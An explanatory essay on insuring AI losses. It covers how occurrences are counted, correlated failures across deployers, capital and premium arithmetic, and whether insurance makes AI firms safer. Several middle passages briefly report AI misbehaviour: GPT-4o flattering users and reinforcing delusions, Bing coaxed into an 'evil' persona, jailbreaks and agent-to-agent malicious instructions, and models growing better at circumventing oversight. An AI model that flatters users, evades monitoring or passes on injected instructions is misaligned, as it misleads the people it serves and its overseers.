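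### One attack or two?

The most expensive dispute of this kind followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. That July, the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center and bought property insurance that covered up to about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Two hijacked planes hit the towers sixteen minutes apart and destroyed both. The loss was far above $3.5 billion, so Silverstein could recover up to that sum if the attacks counted as one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

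About two dozen insurers had agreed to provide the cover, but only one had issued a final policy. The rest had issued binders, which are temporary contracts, so the courts had to work out what wording each insurer had accepted. Silverstein's broker had sent many of them a draft that defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". The insurer Travelers had insisted on its own form, which did not define the term.

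In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a single coordinated plan to crash two planes was at least a "series of similar causes". The three insurers in the case that had accepted the broker's draft therefore faced one occurrence. Where a policy did not define "occurrence", the court thought a jury could reasonably see either two crashes or one attack. In the first trial, a jury found one occurrence for Swiss Re and most of the other insurers. In December 2004 a second jury found two occurrences for nine insurers whose cover followed the Travelers form. In *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, Pasich (2005) valued that finding at up to $1.1 billion. The appeals court upheld both results in 2006, bringing the total available to about $4.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2006).

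Everyone agreed on the number of planes, but the extra $1.1 billion depended on which draft of the policy an insurer was using when it agreed to provide cover.

The same question could affect the online retailer's own insurance. The faulty update cost it $2 million on Monday, and the attack cost it another $3 million on Wednesday. Assume its policy covers both causes and has a $1 million retention per occurrence. The retailer would recover $4 million for one occurrence and $3 million for two. The wording in the broker's draft would probably make these one occurrence, because both losses are at least indirectly attributable to the flaw. If the policy didn't define "occurrence", the insurer could cite *Newmont Mines*, in which heavy snow brought down two parts of a roof several days apart and a jury found two occurrences.

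### What would the single cause be?

If the software firm wants the losses treated as one occurrence, it will probably point to the update, which it released once to everyone. An insurer that wants them treated as 2,000 occurrences will point to each intrusion, or to each deployer's decision to install the product.

The deployers' decisions seem a poor basis for counting losses, because the firm is not liable for its customers' purchases. But in *Stonewall*, a case about asbestos in buildings decided under New York law, a federal appeals court counted each installation separately, reasoning that each one exposed another building to harm. A New York court might reason the same way about 2,000 installations of a flawed program, though the comparison would be weaker if the flaw reached them all through a single automatic update.

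When counting losses, a court has more reason to treat the training fault that produced the flaw as the cause under the model developer's policy than under the software firm's. The World Trade Center court explained that a liability policy gives a court no reason to look further back than the policyholder's own negligence. The developer may have been negligent in training the model, while the firm was negligent in passing on the update without checking it. The same attack could therefore count as a different number of losses for each company. Under English "originating cause" wording, a court might trace both companies' losses back to the training.

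Sometimes the policy's wording determines what counts as one event. In 2025, a Minnesota appeals court ruled on a fitness company's claim for closures during the pandemic. The insurer said the pandemic was one occurrence, with a $1 million limit. The court counted each government's closure order as an occurrence and allowed 29 limits, according to the National Law Review. If a policy covered government orders to stop using a dangerous AI model, a business with branches in many places could also argue that each order was a separate occurrence.

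A security flaw is a specific cause that people can identify. Suppose instead that refund agents at 2,000 shops approve false claims because the underlying model tends to accept what customers say. A court could treat that tendency as one cause or each refund as a separate mistake. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should say when losses count as one, for instance when similar false outputs come from the same bad dataset. That is sensible, but it will help only if an investigator can trace the outputs to the dataset. It would be easier to prove that the losses came from one version of a model within a fixed number of hours. Property insurers already use time limits like this to decide which storm damage belongs to one occurrence.

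### When the insurer counts its own losses

An insurer that has told a customer that the attack was many events may need to tell its reinsurers that it was one. For example, an insurer might have sold cyber policies to 400 of the deployers and owe each of them $2 million, or $800 million in total. Its reinsurance might pay up to $700 million for losses above $100 million from any one event. The reinsurers would then owe $700 million if the attack counts as one event, but nothing if it counts as 400, because each $2 million loss would fall below the $100 million threshold.

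The insurer may have no way to make the number of losses under its policies match the number under its reinsurance. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field*, the insurance grouped claims by originating cause and the reinsurance grouped them by event, and the House of Lords refused to treat the two as equivalent.

Even with perfect policy wording, an insurer would not know how many of its policies one failure can reach. Trout and colleagues identify several sources of accumulation risk, and the most obvious is reliance on the same few models. By their figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of deployments. That percentage comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and elsewhere in the paper they apply it only to businesses' use of models through the providers' programming interfaces. The concentration is probably real, but an insurer should not assume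 the same share applies to its own customers.

A model can cause trouble without crashing. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after users complained that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Every product that picked up such a change could start making the same bad decisions at the same time. A provider can also change many customers' risks by retiring a model.

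Cloud computing adds a second layer of dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 percent of the cloud services that AI agents run on, so two model providers that look independent may rely on the same cloud service and fail together. Popular applications create the same problem on a smaller scale. Trout and colleagues mention a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. The software firm in the running example is in a similar position.

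Some weaknesses affect AI models from every provider. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that defeat many models' safeguards, and malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. A flaw in a protocol that most agents use to connect to other software could be just as widespread. Attacks that could hit all AI agents at once are still only demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

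A change in the law can also hit unrelated companies. If an appeals court decided that developers owe a duty to prevent purely financial losses, every liability insurer with AI customers would immediately face more claims. Companies can't switch legal systems as easily as they can switch models. Trout and colleagues compare this risk to the 1980s, when unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped push American liability insurance close to collapse.

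### When no single agent has failed

Agents can also cause losses by interacting. Trout and colleagues use three categories of failure from Hammond and others: agents fail to coordinate, pursue conflicting goals, or cooperate against people's interests. Feedback can make any of these worse, as when one trading program's sales lower a price and cause other programs to sell.

This loss is hard to insure because each agent may have worked as its maker intended. An exclusion for upstream model failures might not apply, and a court counting occurrences would have no defect, release or attacker to identify as the cause. The interaction could be the event, but insurers have not agreed on how a policy should describe it.

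The evidence is still thin. In early 2023, people persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as an "evil" character and posted the results online. Its web searches then returned those posts, which made the character easier to bring out again. In more recent experiments, agents kept talking and working together for at least nine days without human oversight. These incidents are far from a financial catastrophe. But Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time, so the lack of alarming results is only mildly reassuring.

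### How far do backups and patches help?

Two things make a simultaneous failure less likely than the 80 percent figure suggests. Each large provider offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Trout and colleagues also say that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. That would help a lot in an ordinary outage, provided the second provider could handle the extra traffic. It would not recover stolen data, and it might not help if both models had the same weakness.

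Rapid patching also reduces the danger. AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to harm people than asbestos did. But frequent updates can also spread new flaws quickly, as happened in the running example.

In July 2024, a single faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. Parametrix, a firm that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, mainly because large companies had high retentions and low limits.

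At the same rate, insurers would pay $1 billion to $2 billion of the $10 billion in the running example. The comparison is rough, since smaller businesses buy different cover and CrowdStrike's failure involved no attacker. Insurers got through that failure comfortably partly because their customers bore most of the loss. If businesses buy the much higher limits that Trout and colleagues think they need, the next failure of that size will cost insurers considerably more.

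## Can insurers price the largest AI losses and find the capital?

To sell those higher limits, insurers have to charge enough for them and have the money to pay claims after a very bad year. Both are difficult when one failure can affect thousands of policyholders, even if everyone agrees on how likely that failure is.

### What goes into a premium

In simplified form, an insurer needs to charge:

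Premium = expected loss + expenses + (cost of capital × capital held)

The expected loss is the average amount the insurer would pay per year over a very long period. Expenses include staff, brokers' commissions and claims handling. Capital is money the insurer holds to cover years when claims far exceed the average. Investors supply it, and they want a return because they might lose it.

The European Union's solvency rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Premiums pay for the expected loss, so the capital only has to cover the rest of a 1-in-200-year loss.

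Suppose one insurer sells a policy with a $5 million limit to each of the 2,000 deployers, and each deployer has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the full $5 million. On average, 20 will claim each year, so the expected annual loss is $100 million. If their failures are independent, the number of claims will exceed 32 less than once in 200 years. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

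With an 8 percent cost of capital and no expenses, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | About $160 million | $10 billion |
| Capital held | About $60 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | About $5 million | $792 million |
| Premium per policy | About $52,000 | About $446,000 |

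In the second case, nearly 90 percent of the premium pays for capital that sits unused in most years. The online retailer would have to pay $446,000 a year for a policy that pays out $50,000 a year on average. It might buy the policy if a $5 million loss would bankrupt it, but most businesses would probably decline.

The insurer can't solve this by selling fewer policies. With 100 customers who all fail together, it would need $495 million of capital and would still have to charge each one $446,000. Sharing the 2,000 policies among twenty insurers doesn't help either, because together they would need the same $9.9 billion. Insurers therefore have a strong incentive to exclude failures of the upstream model, which brings the price back towards $52,000 but removes cover for the loss that deployers most need insured.

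Most real portfolios lie between these extremes, and the mixed cases can be the most dangerous. Suppose each deployer's 1 percent chance consists of a 0.4 percent chance of a shared failure and a 0.6 percent chance of a separate one. The shared failure happens once in 250 years on average, so the 1-in-200-year test doesn't cover it, and the insurer needs to prepare for a loss of only about $120 million. It could charge about $51,000 per policy, look healthy to its regulator, and still owe $10 billion if the shared failure happened. Switzerland's rules instead use the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years, which is about $4 billion in this example.

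### Averages that mislead

Insurers usually estimate the expected loss from past claims. This works well for car accidents, where no single crash changes the average much, but badly when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones make up a large part of the total.

Suppose AI incidents cost an insurer $100 million in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1-in-500 chance of an additional $50 billion catastrophe. The true average is $200 million a year. An insurer with 20 years of records has a 96 percent chance of never having seen the catastrophe, in which case it will estimate $100 million and charge half of what it should. If the catastrophe happened once in those 20 years, the insurer would estimate $2.6 billion a year, 13 times the true average.

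Policy limits make heavy-tailed losses easier to price because they cap what the insurer pays. For example, suppose every loss is at least $1 million, one in ten exceeds $10 million, one in a hundred exceeds $100 million, and so on without end. The average loss under this Pareto distribution is infinite. But with a policy limit of *L* million dollars, the insurer pays an average of 1 + ln(*L*) million dollars per loss. That is $3.3 million with a $10 million limit and $7.9 million with a $1 billion limit.

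The average payment under the higher limit is much more sensitive to mistakes, though. If the share of losses above $10 million is 16 percent rather than 10 percent, and the rest of the curve shifts to match, the average payment rises by about a fifth under the $10 million policy and doubles under the $1 billion one. An insurer with 50 past losses would expect about five above $10 million if the true share were 10 percent and eight if it were 16 percent, but it could easily see either number by luck. So a claims history good enough for pricing a $10 million policy may be nearly useless for pricing a $1 billion one.

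### Claims from an older technology

These calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Trout and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because the length of tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, an insurer that prices its 2027 policies from 2025 claims is using data on agents whose longest tasks were about a sixty-fourth as long as those of the agents it is insuring.

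A longer task usually gives the agent more access to a business's systems and more steps before anyone checks its work, though it does not necessarily mean a larger loss. Trout and colleagues think that the most serious incidents are getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025, and that AI models are gaining abilities faster than reliability. A few lawsuits are weak evidence for a trend, but their other example is stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Insurers cannot tell from 2025 claims what attackers would do with a tool like that.

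Newer models could also make fewer mistakes, in which case insurers that set prices from old claims would charge too much. But Anthropic is not confident that they will. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

Rapid growth also makes the existing figures hard to interpret. CSIS cites data from the insurance firm Testudo showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137 percent in 2024–25. According to Trout and colleagues, businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300 percent in 2025. Lawsuits per dollar of spending may therefore have fallen. That could mean AI became safer, or just that people take a year or two to sue.

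### When nobody knows the odds

An insurer that knows the chance of a loss is 1 percent is in a better position than one whose best guess is 1 percent. Economists call the second situation ambiguity. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and at what price) and reinsurers and found that all three groups were averse to ambiguity.

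Insurers have a good reason to charge more when they are unsure of a probability, because a wrong estimate affects every policy at once. Suppose the insurer in the first example thinks there is a 90 percent chance that each deployer's yearly risk is 0.2 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 8.2 percent. The average is still 1 percent, and the failures are still independent once the true figure is known. But the 1-in-200-year loss rises from about $160 million to about $920 million, and the premium rises from about $52,000 to about $83,000. Unsettled law has a similar effect, because a single ruling on developers' duties could raise the expected cost of every liability policy.

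CSIS applies the Berliner criteria, a standard checklist that insurers have used for over four decades to judge whether a risk is insurable. Citing a Geneva Association assessment, it says generative AI fails three of the nine criteria: maximum possible loss, loss frequency, and information asymmetry. It is less consistent about the other six, describing five as under strain in one place and all six as at risk in another.

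CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental of these failures. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their stated safeguards exist. This leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of the 2,000 deployers are careful and have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a $5 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 1.5 percent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone about $50,000, before capital costs. The careful deployers expect to lose only $25,000 a year, so many may not buy. If none of them buy, the insurer must raise the price to $75,000.

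Underwriters may be underestimating this problem. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the surveys asked different people different questions and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

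### Testing models instead of counting claims

If claims data are scarce and out of date, an insurer could test the AI instead. Trout and colleagues recommend using the results as "quasi-actuarial" data. They compare this to cyber insurance, where an insurer can learn about a company's defenses by having someone try to break in.

For the retailer's refund agent, an insurer might run 10,000 simulated requests and find that the agent wrongly approves 20 of them, at an average cost of $500. If the agent handles a million real requests a year, the insurer would expect about 2,000 mistakes, costing $1 million in total. The insurer can produce that estimate in days and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

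This approach should work well for small, frequent errors. It is much weaker for rare disasters, which make the largest policies hard to price. Suppose the insurer worries that the agent might empty the retailer's bank account, and this happens in none of the 10,000 tests. Statistically, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or up to 300 disasters in a million real requests. Ruling out even one a year would take millions of realistic tests.

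The tests may not be realistic, either. A fraudster will keep trying until something works, and then share it with others. A software firm whose premium depends on a test has reason to tune its product to that test. According to Mills, Anthropic's filing also warns that models are becoming harder to monitor as they get better at circumventing oversight. An insurer therefore can't assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the test.

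A good score for one agent also doesn't show whether 2,000 agents will fail together. To learn that, the insurer would have to run the same tests on products built on different models and see whether the same inputs make them all fail. This would be useful, but it would find only the shared weaknesses that somebody had thought to test for.

Insurers could use cruder measures instead. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who also led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expects premiums to depend heavily on easily verified facts, such as the size of a company's operations and the sector in which it uses AI. Trout argues that such measures keep an insurer's total claims in line with its premiums, even if they do not separate careful customers from careless ones. That is a reasonable hope for ordinary losses, but an insurer could not have learned from size or sector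 that 2,000 of its customers shared a flaw.

### How well have insurers priced catastrophes before?

Trout's article also examines how insurers coped with four catastrophic risks for which they had little or no history. Trout concludes that insurers do well with risks they recognize but cannot measure precisely ("known unknowns") and fail badly with risks they never considered ("unknown unknowns"). The four cases support a more cautious version of this conclusion.

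American insurers have covered nuclear plants since the 1950s through a joint pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. In 1981, researchers calculated from the premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was much closer to the actual rate.

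This is the best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe with hardly any past claims, but it has two weaknesses. Premiums include the cost of capital, so estimating the chance of loss from them can make insurers look more pessimistic than they are. In the example of the 2,000 deployers who all fail together, a premium of $446,000 for $5 million of cover would suggest a 9 percent chance of loss, when the true chance was 1 percent. The 1981 study also came out two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which may already have affected the premiums.

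The pool had advantages that AI insurers lack. Its engineers inspect each site, and their ratings agree fairly well with the government regulator's. Reactors also change slowly. The pool's limits were low, and Trout notes that its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957. Congress had provided a government backstop for larger losses.

In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Yet cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4 percent that year, below the 40 to 60 percent that insurers typically aim for. Trout also finds that among insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, even the worst-hit rarely had a loss ratio above about 130 percent, and they typically recovered within a year or two. Trout takes this as evidence that the industry had successfully priced in such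 attacks.

The NotPetya part of this argument is weak. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Cyber insurers had a good year partly because other insurers, who had not priced the risk at all, faced the largest claims.

Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly protected home computers and gave criminals new ways to frighten people. That probably contributed, but ransomware gangs had already begun demanding larger sums and threatening to publish stolen data before the pandemic. Cyber insurers then raised their prices and became profitable again, which suggests that they can correct a mistake quickly when it leads to a bad year or two. They have not yet faced a true catastrophe. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a 1-in-250-year attack would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States alone, ten times as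 much as NotPetya. Cyber policies also contain many exclusions and sublimits for catastrophes, so some of the profit comes from not covering the worst losses.

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard business policies without charging for it. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

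This is the closest match to silent AI cover, because insurers had again taken on a risk without pricing it. It also shows how insurers react to ambiguity after a shock. The true risk to O'Hare had surely not increased 275 times overnight, but insurers no longer knew how large it was and had much less capital left. Companies have since developed models of terrorism risk, which underwriters say are very uncertain but better than nothing.

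Life insurers model epidemics explicitly, and they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption policies because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but lost in court. Their losses were harder to predict because they depended on whether governments would close restaurants and how judges would interpret the policies, while life insurers only had to estimate how many people might die.

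Known and unknown risks are much easier to tell apart in hindsight. Insurers in 2001 knew about terrorism, and Trout mentions earlier attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not imagined one a hundred times larger. Property insurers had heard of pandemics too. Today's insurers know that AI could cause large losses, since dozens have asked regulators for permission to exclude it, but they may not have foreseen how a catastrophe would lead to claims on their policies.

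The four cases suggest that insurers could price AI losses of a kind they have specifically studied, if they kept limits modest and changed prices often. An outage at a major model provider might qualify, since insurers already model cloud outages. The cases offer much less support for setting high limits on losses that nobody has described yet, or for expecting an insurer to survive its first catastrophe and learn from it.

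### How much insurance do AI developers have?

AI developers would be among the biggest buyers of high coverage limits, but the largest of them may be unable to buy enough. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, ahead of its first public sale of shares, warns that the company's policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also said the harm might be too large or too unfamiliar for all insurers together to cover.

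Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly so that shareholders can't later say they weren't warned. The warning is therefore not a forecast, but it may not be an exaggeration either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, accuses the company of downplaying the danger.

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities. Because every insurance policy has a maximum, no combination of policies could fully match them. Anthropic's insurance program may also be fairly new, since by April 2026 the company was advertising for a head of insurance to build the function "from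 the ground up".

The amount of OpenAI's cover is less certain. The news site Semafor, summarizing a Financial Times report, puts it at up to $300 million but notes that the figure is disputed. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, apparently a copy of that report, quotes a second source who said the true figure was much lower. The reports seem to date from 2025, so OpenAI may have bought more cover since. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

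In the same article, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says of insurance for model developers that "we don't yet have enough capacity". He thinks insurers could afford an isolated large claim, but not a mistake by an AI provider that turns into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The largest developers could pay for large losses themselves. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Even if it were liable for the entire $10 billion in the running example, it could pay with less than a tenth of that money. But Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of its agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. A disaster that drove customers away would leave Anthropic owing damages and computing bills at the same time.

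The software firm in the example has no such reserves. A company that builds a popular product on somebody else's model can cause losses on the same scale as the model's developer can, but it has a tiny fraction of the developer's money to pay for them.

### How much could private insurers bear?

These figures measure different things, but together they show how far the available cover is from the possible losses:

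| What it is | Amount |
|---|---|
| Highest limits on specialist AI policies, per customer (CSIS) | $25 million to $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover, disputed (Semafor) | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement (Sellers) | $1.5 billion |
| Insured losses from NotPetya (Trout) | About $3 billion |
| The attack on 2,000 deployers (invented) | $10 billion |
| Insured losses from a 1-in-250-year US cyberattack (estimate cited by Trout) | $30 billion |
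| Insured losses from September 11, in 2001 dollars (Trout) | $32.5 billion |
| Direct damage in an AI catastrophe scenario (Trout and colleagues) | About $100 billion |

Insurers and reinsurers hold hundreds of billions of dollars of capital, so a shortage of money is not the main reason for the gap. In several recent years they have paid out more than $100 billion for natural disasters. They can do this because a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan rarely happen in the same year, so the same capital can cover both.

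An insurer could also use some of that capital for AI, since software flaws and hurricanes are unrelated. It would then need less than $9.9 billion in extra capital to cover the 2,000 deployers, so the $446,000 premium is probably too high for a large, diversified company. But AI risk diversifies less well than earthquake risk. One failure could lead to claims under cyber, property, professional liability and D&O policies at once. Insurers also invest part of their premiums in shares, and a serious AI disaster could cause share prices to fall just when insurers needed to sell.

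Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer large companies AI cover in the billions of dollars by 2030, if the industry cooperates on data collection, testing and catastrophe modeling. Whether the capital exists depends mostly on how correlated the losses are. Suppose 100 companies each buy $2 billion of cover, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of losing all of it. If the failures are independent, the 1-in-200-year loss is $8 billion, which the market could handle. If they all fail together, it is $200 billion, more than six times what insurers lost on September 11. CSIS says that no insurer has credibly priced the risk that one model's failure causes thousands of losses.

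Better data would help insurers tell which of these two situations they are in, and might persuade some of them to offer more. It would not make the failures less correlated. To reduce the capital they need, insurers would have to sell to customers that rely on different models and cloud services, or exclude the shared failures. Otherwise they would need money from outside the industry, such as from catastrophe bond investors or a government.

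Capital can also disappear after a disaster, when businesses need it most. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They point to the months after September 11, when the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. The estimate of trillions is speculative because it depends on how markets and governments would respond. The withdrawal of cover is much easier to predict. An insurer that had just paid out most of its capital, and no longer trusted its estimate of the risk, would have little choice but to stop selling the cover or charge far more for it.

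## Does insurance make AI companies more careful?

An insurer saves money when its customers prevent a disaster, so it has a reason to make them more careful. But a company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to take care, which is called moral hazard. Which effect is larger depends partly on how careful the company would be without insurance.

### Damages that a company cannot pay

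Suppose a model developer could spend $20 million a year on extra security. This would halve the yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage to other people, from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. On average the precaution prevents $50 million of damage a year, so it is worth the money. But if the developer has only $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, however much it owes. Halving the risk is then worth only $5 million a year to its owners, so they would rather keep the $20 million.

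Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages it might owe. One remedy is a law that makes such companies buy liability insurance. If the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects, and lowers the premium for a developer that takes the precaution, the developer gains more from being careful. How much more depends on the policy's limit. In this table the policy pays first and the developer's own $10 billion pays next:

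| Limit of the compulsory policy | Yearly cut in the premium | Total yearly benefit to the developer | Worth spending $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None | $5 million | No |
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $15 million | No |
| $30 billion | $15 million | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $90 billion | $45 million | $50 million | Yes |

Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover from all its policies combined. A law that required that much cover would triple the developer's incentive. The developer still would not pay for this precaution, but it would pay for one that cost $12 million.

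The table assumes that the insurer notices the precaution. If the premium is the same with or without the extra security, the developer gains only $5 million from it under any of these policies. Under a $100 billion policy with a flat premium, the developer would gain nothing, because the insurer would pay for the whole loss.

The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it, since much of the premium would pay for damage that the victims would otherwise bear. Trout cites pollution research that found judgment-proof companies take less care, and a study of drilling companies in which an insurance requirement helped. A law could instead require companies to hold more assets of their own. Economists disagree about which works better, and it seems to depend on whether a company's precautions mainly affect the likelihood of an accident or its size.

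### Does the problem fit trillion-dollar companies?

In 2025 Trout judged that a $20 billion liability would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had assets worth hundreds of billions, but could bankrupt smaller start-ups. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion. Those valuations are now out of date. By November 2026 the stock market valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion.

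Even a highly valued AI company might be unable to pay the victims of a disaster. Much of its value lies in its software, its reputation and its staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Customers, employees and investors might leave within weeks of a disaster, so a company recently worth $1 trillion could have far less money to pay victims.

The prospect of such a collapse should make the owners more careful. Suppose they would lose $900 billion of the company's value. Halving a 0.1 percent annual chance of that loss is worth $450 million a year to them, nine times the expected damage it prevents. Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the fear of losing future profits can make a company more careful than it should be. So a very valuable company could have a strong reason to protect people from a disaster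 even if it would fail to compensate them afterward.

The same model gives the opposite result when a company is more likely to fail through poor profits than through a lawsuit. Trout thinks this is true of many AI start-ups, since they lose money quickly and have promised investors rapid growth. For them, and perhaps for the largest companies too, the expensive precautions are those that take time. If delaying a release raised the chance of losing that $900 billion to a competitor by 0.1 percentage points, the delay would cost the owners $900 million, twice what the added safety is worth to them.

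Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it led Trout to abandon an earlier view that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem. Judgment-proofness is still a serious problem for the software firm in the running example, which could cause a $10 billion loss but has only a tiny fraction of that to pay with.

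### When insurance reduces harm overall

Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Suppose a developer causes an average of $100 million of harm a year without insurance. Once insured, it takes less care, and the harm rises to $115 million. If the insurer's efforts then reduce the harm to $90 million, insurance has a net regulatory effect of $10 million a year. If they reduce it only to $110 million, insurance has made the public worse off, even though the insurer can truthfully report that it made its customer safer.

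Insurance can help only if the company was taking too little care to begin with. When a product harms its own customers, they may stop buying it, so the seller has a reason to fix it whatever its insurer does. For example, an online retailer whose refund agent keeps making mistakes will switch to a different agent. Harm to strangers doesn't affect sales in this way, so Trout expects insurers to do the most good for catastrophes that hit third parties. The attack on the 2,000 deployers falls somewhere in between, because they are customers but few of them could have judged the risk of a hidden flaw.

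Trout gives several other reasons why AI developers may neglect catastrophic risks. Developers are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be optimistic. One developer's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each would like the others to pay for prevention. Each would also like the others to pay for safety research, because competitors can use the results for free. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI who is otherwise very optimistic about liability accepts that it can't solve the research problem alone.

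Insurers have several tools for making customers safer:

- Risk-based premiums reward precautions, as in the table above.
- Retentions matter most for small losses. A $1 million retention gives the retailer a good reason to watch its refund agent, but it means little to a developer facing a $100 billion claim.
- Inspection shows the insurer what the customer really does. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer.
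- Conditions make cover depend on particular safeguards. Many cyber insurers insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.
- Safety research can pay for itself if it reduces claims from many customers. Car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Insurers do not use these tools equally on everyone. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. The evidence on pollution fits this. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from small, frequent spills only slightly, and in some cases increased it. It seems to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, though insurers understand tanks far better than AI models.

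### What happened in cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims data to learn which defenses worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but security did not improve as hoped.

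One reason was that insurers relied on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it has left some old accounts without it. Since insurers could not tell good security from bad, most set premiums by revenue and industry. Priced this way, two AI developers with the same revenue would pay the same premium, even if only one had spent $20 million on security.

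Insurers could have looked more closely, but they avoided doing so because intrusive checks might have driven customers to less demanding competitors, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The lawyers that insurers hired to manage an incident also sometimes kept the investigators' findings out of the records, in case a plaintiff obtained them, so an insurer could pay a claim without learning which safeguards had been in place.

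Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI risks even harder to reduce. Companies do not have to report most AI incidents, and a victim may never learn that an attacker used AI. Experts do not agree on which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who could check them. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for accidents that are frequent and hard to hide, such as crashes of self-driving cars. In other cases, they predict that insurers will help AI companies limit their liability without making their systems much safer. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead, but they admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same problems.

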